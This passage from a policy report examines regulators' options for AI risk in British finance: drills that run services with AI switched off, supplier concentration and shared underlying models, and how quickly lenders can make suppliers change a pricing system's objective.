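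British financial firms already set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest disruption they could allow before it caused intolerable harm. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within it. Regulators could ask firms to show that, with their AI systems switched off, they can return to human operation within that limit. The most informative drill would test all the firms that use the same supplier on the same day, perhaps as a paper exercise at first, because it would show whether they were all counting on the same temporary staff.

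Dependence on outside suppliers is the best documented of the four. Third parties provided 17% of AI uses in British finance in 2022 and a third in 2024, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The share seems to have kept rising, to 39% in 2026, although the surveys aren't strictly comparable.

The number of suppliers matters as well as their share. In 2024 the three largest suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the times firms named a cloud provider, 44% for model providers and 33% for data providers. These percentages don't show how much work would stop if a supplier failed. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent outages of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as showing that financial institutions need to avoid relying on a single provider of critical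 software.

Counting contracts can hide a sector's dependence on a single model. Suppose ten lenders buy credit models from five companies, but four of those companies, which serve eight of the lenders, build on the same underlying model. A fault in that model can affect all eight lenders, even though the sector has five suppliers. A regulator therefore has to ask suppliers about their own suppliers.

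Who can change the objective is the hardest of the four to quantify, but a regulator can test it. The regulator could ask a lender to stop its pricing system from charging more to borrowers with few alternatives, then record how long the change takes and who has to make it. Some lenders would change a setting the same day, while others would have to ask a supplier that serves many other customers and may refuse. In the 2026 survey, 81% of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts to manage their most important third-party systems. A contract can give a lender the right to demand a change, but the lender may still depend on the supplier to make it and confirm that it worked.
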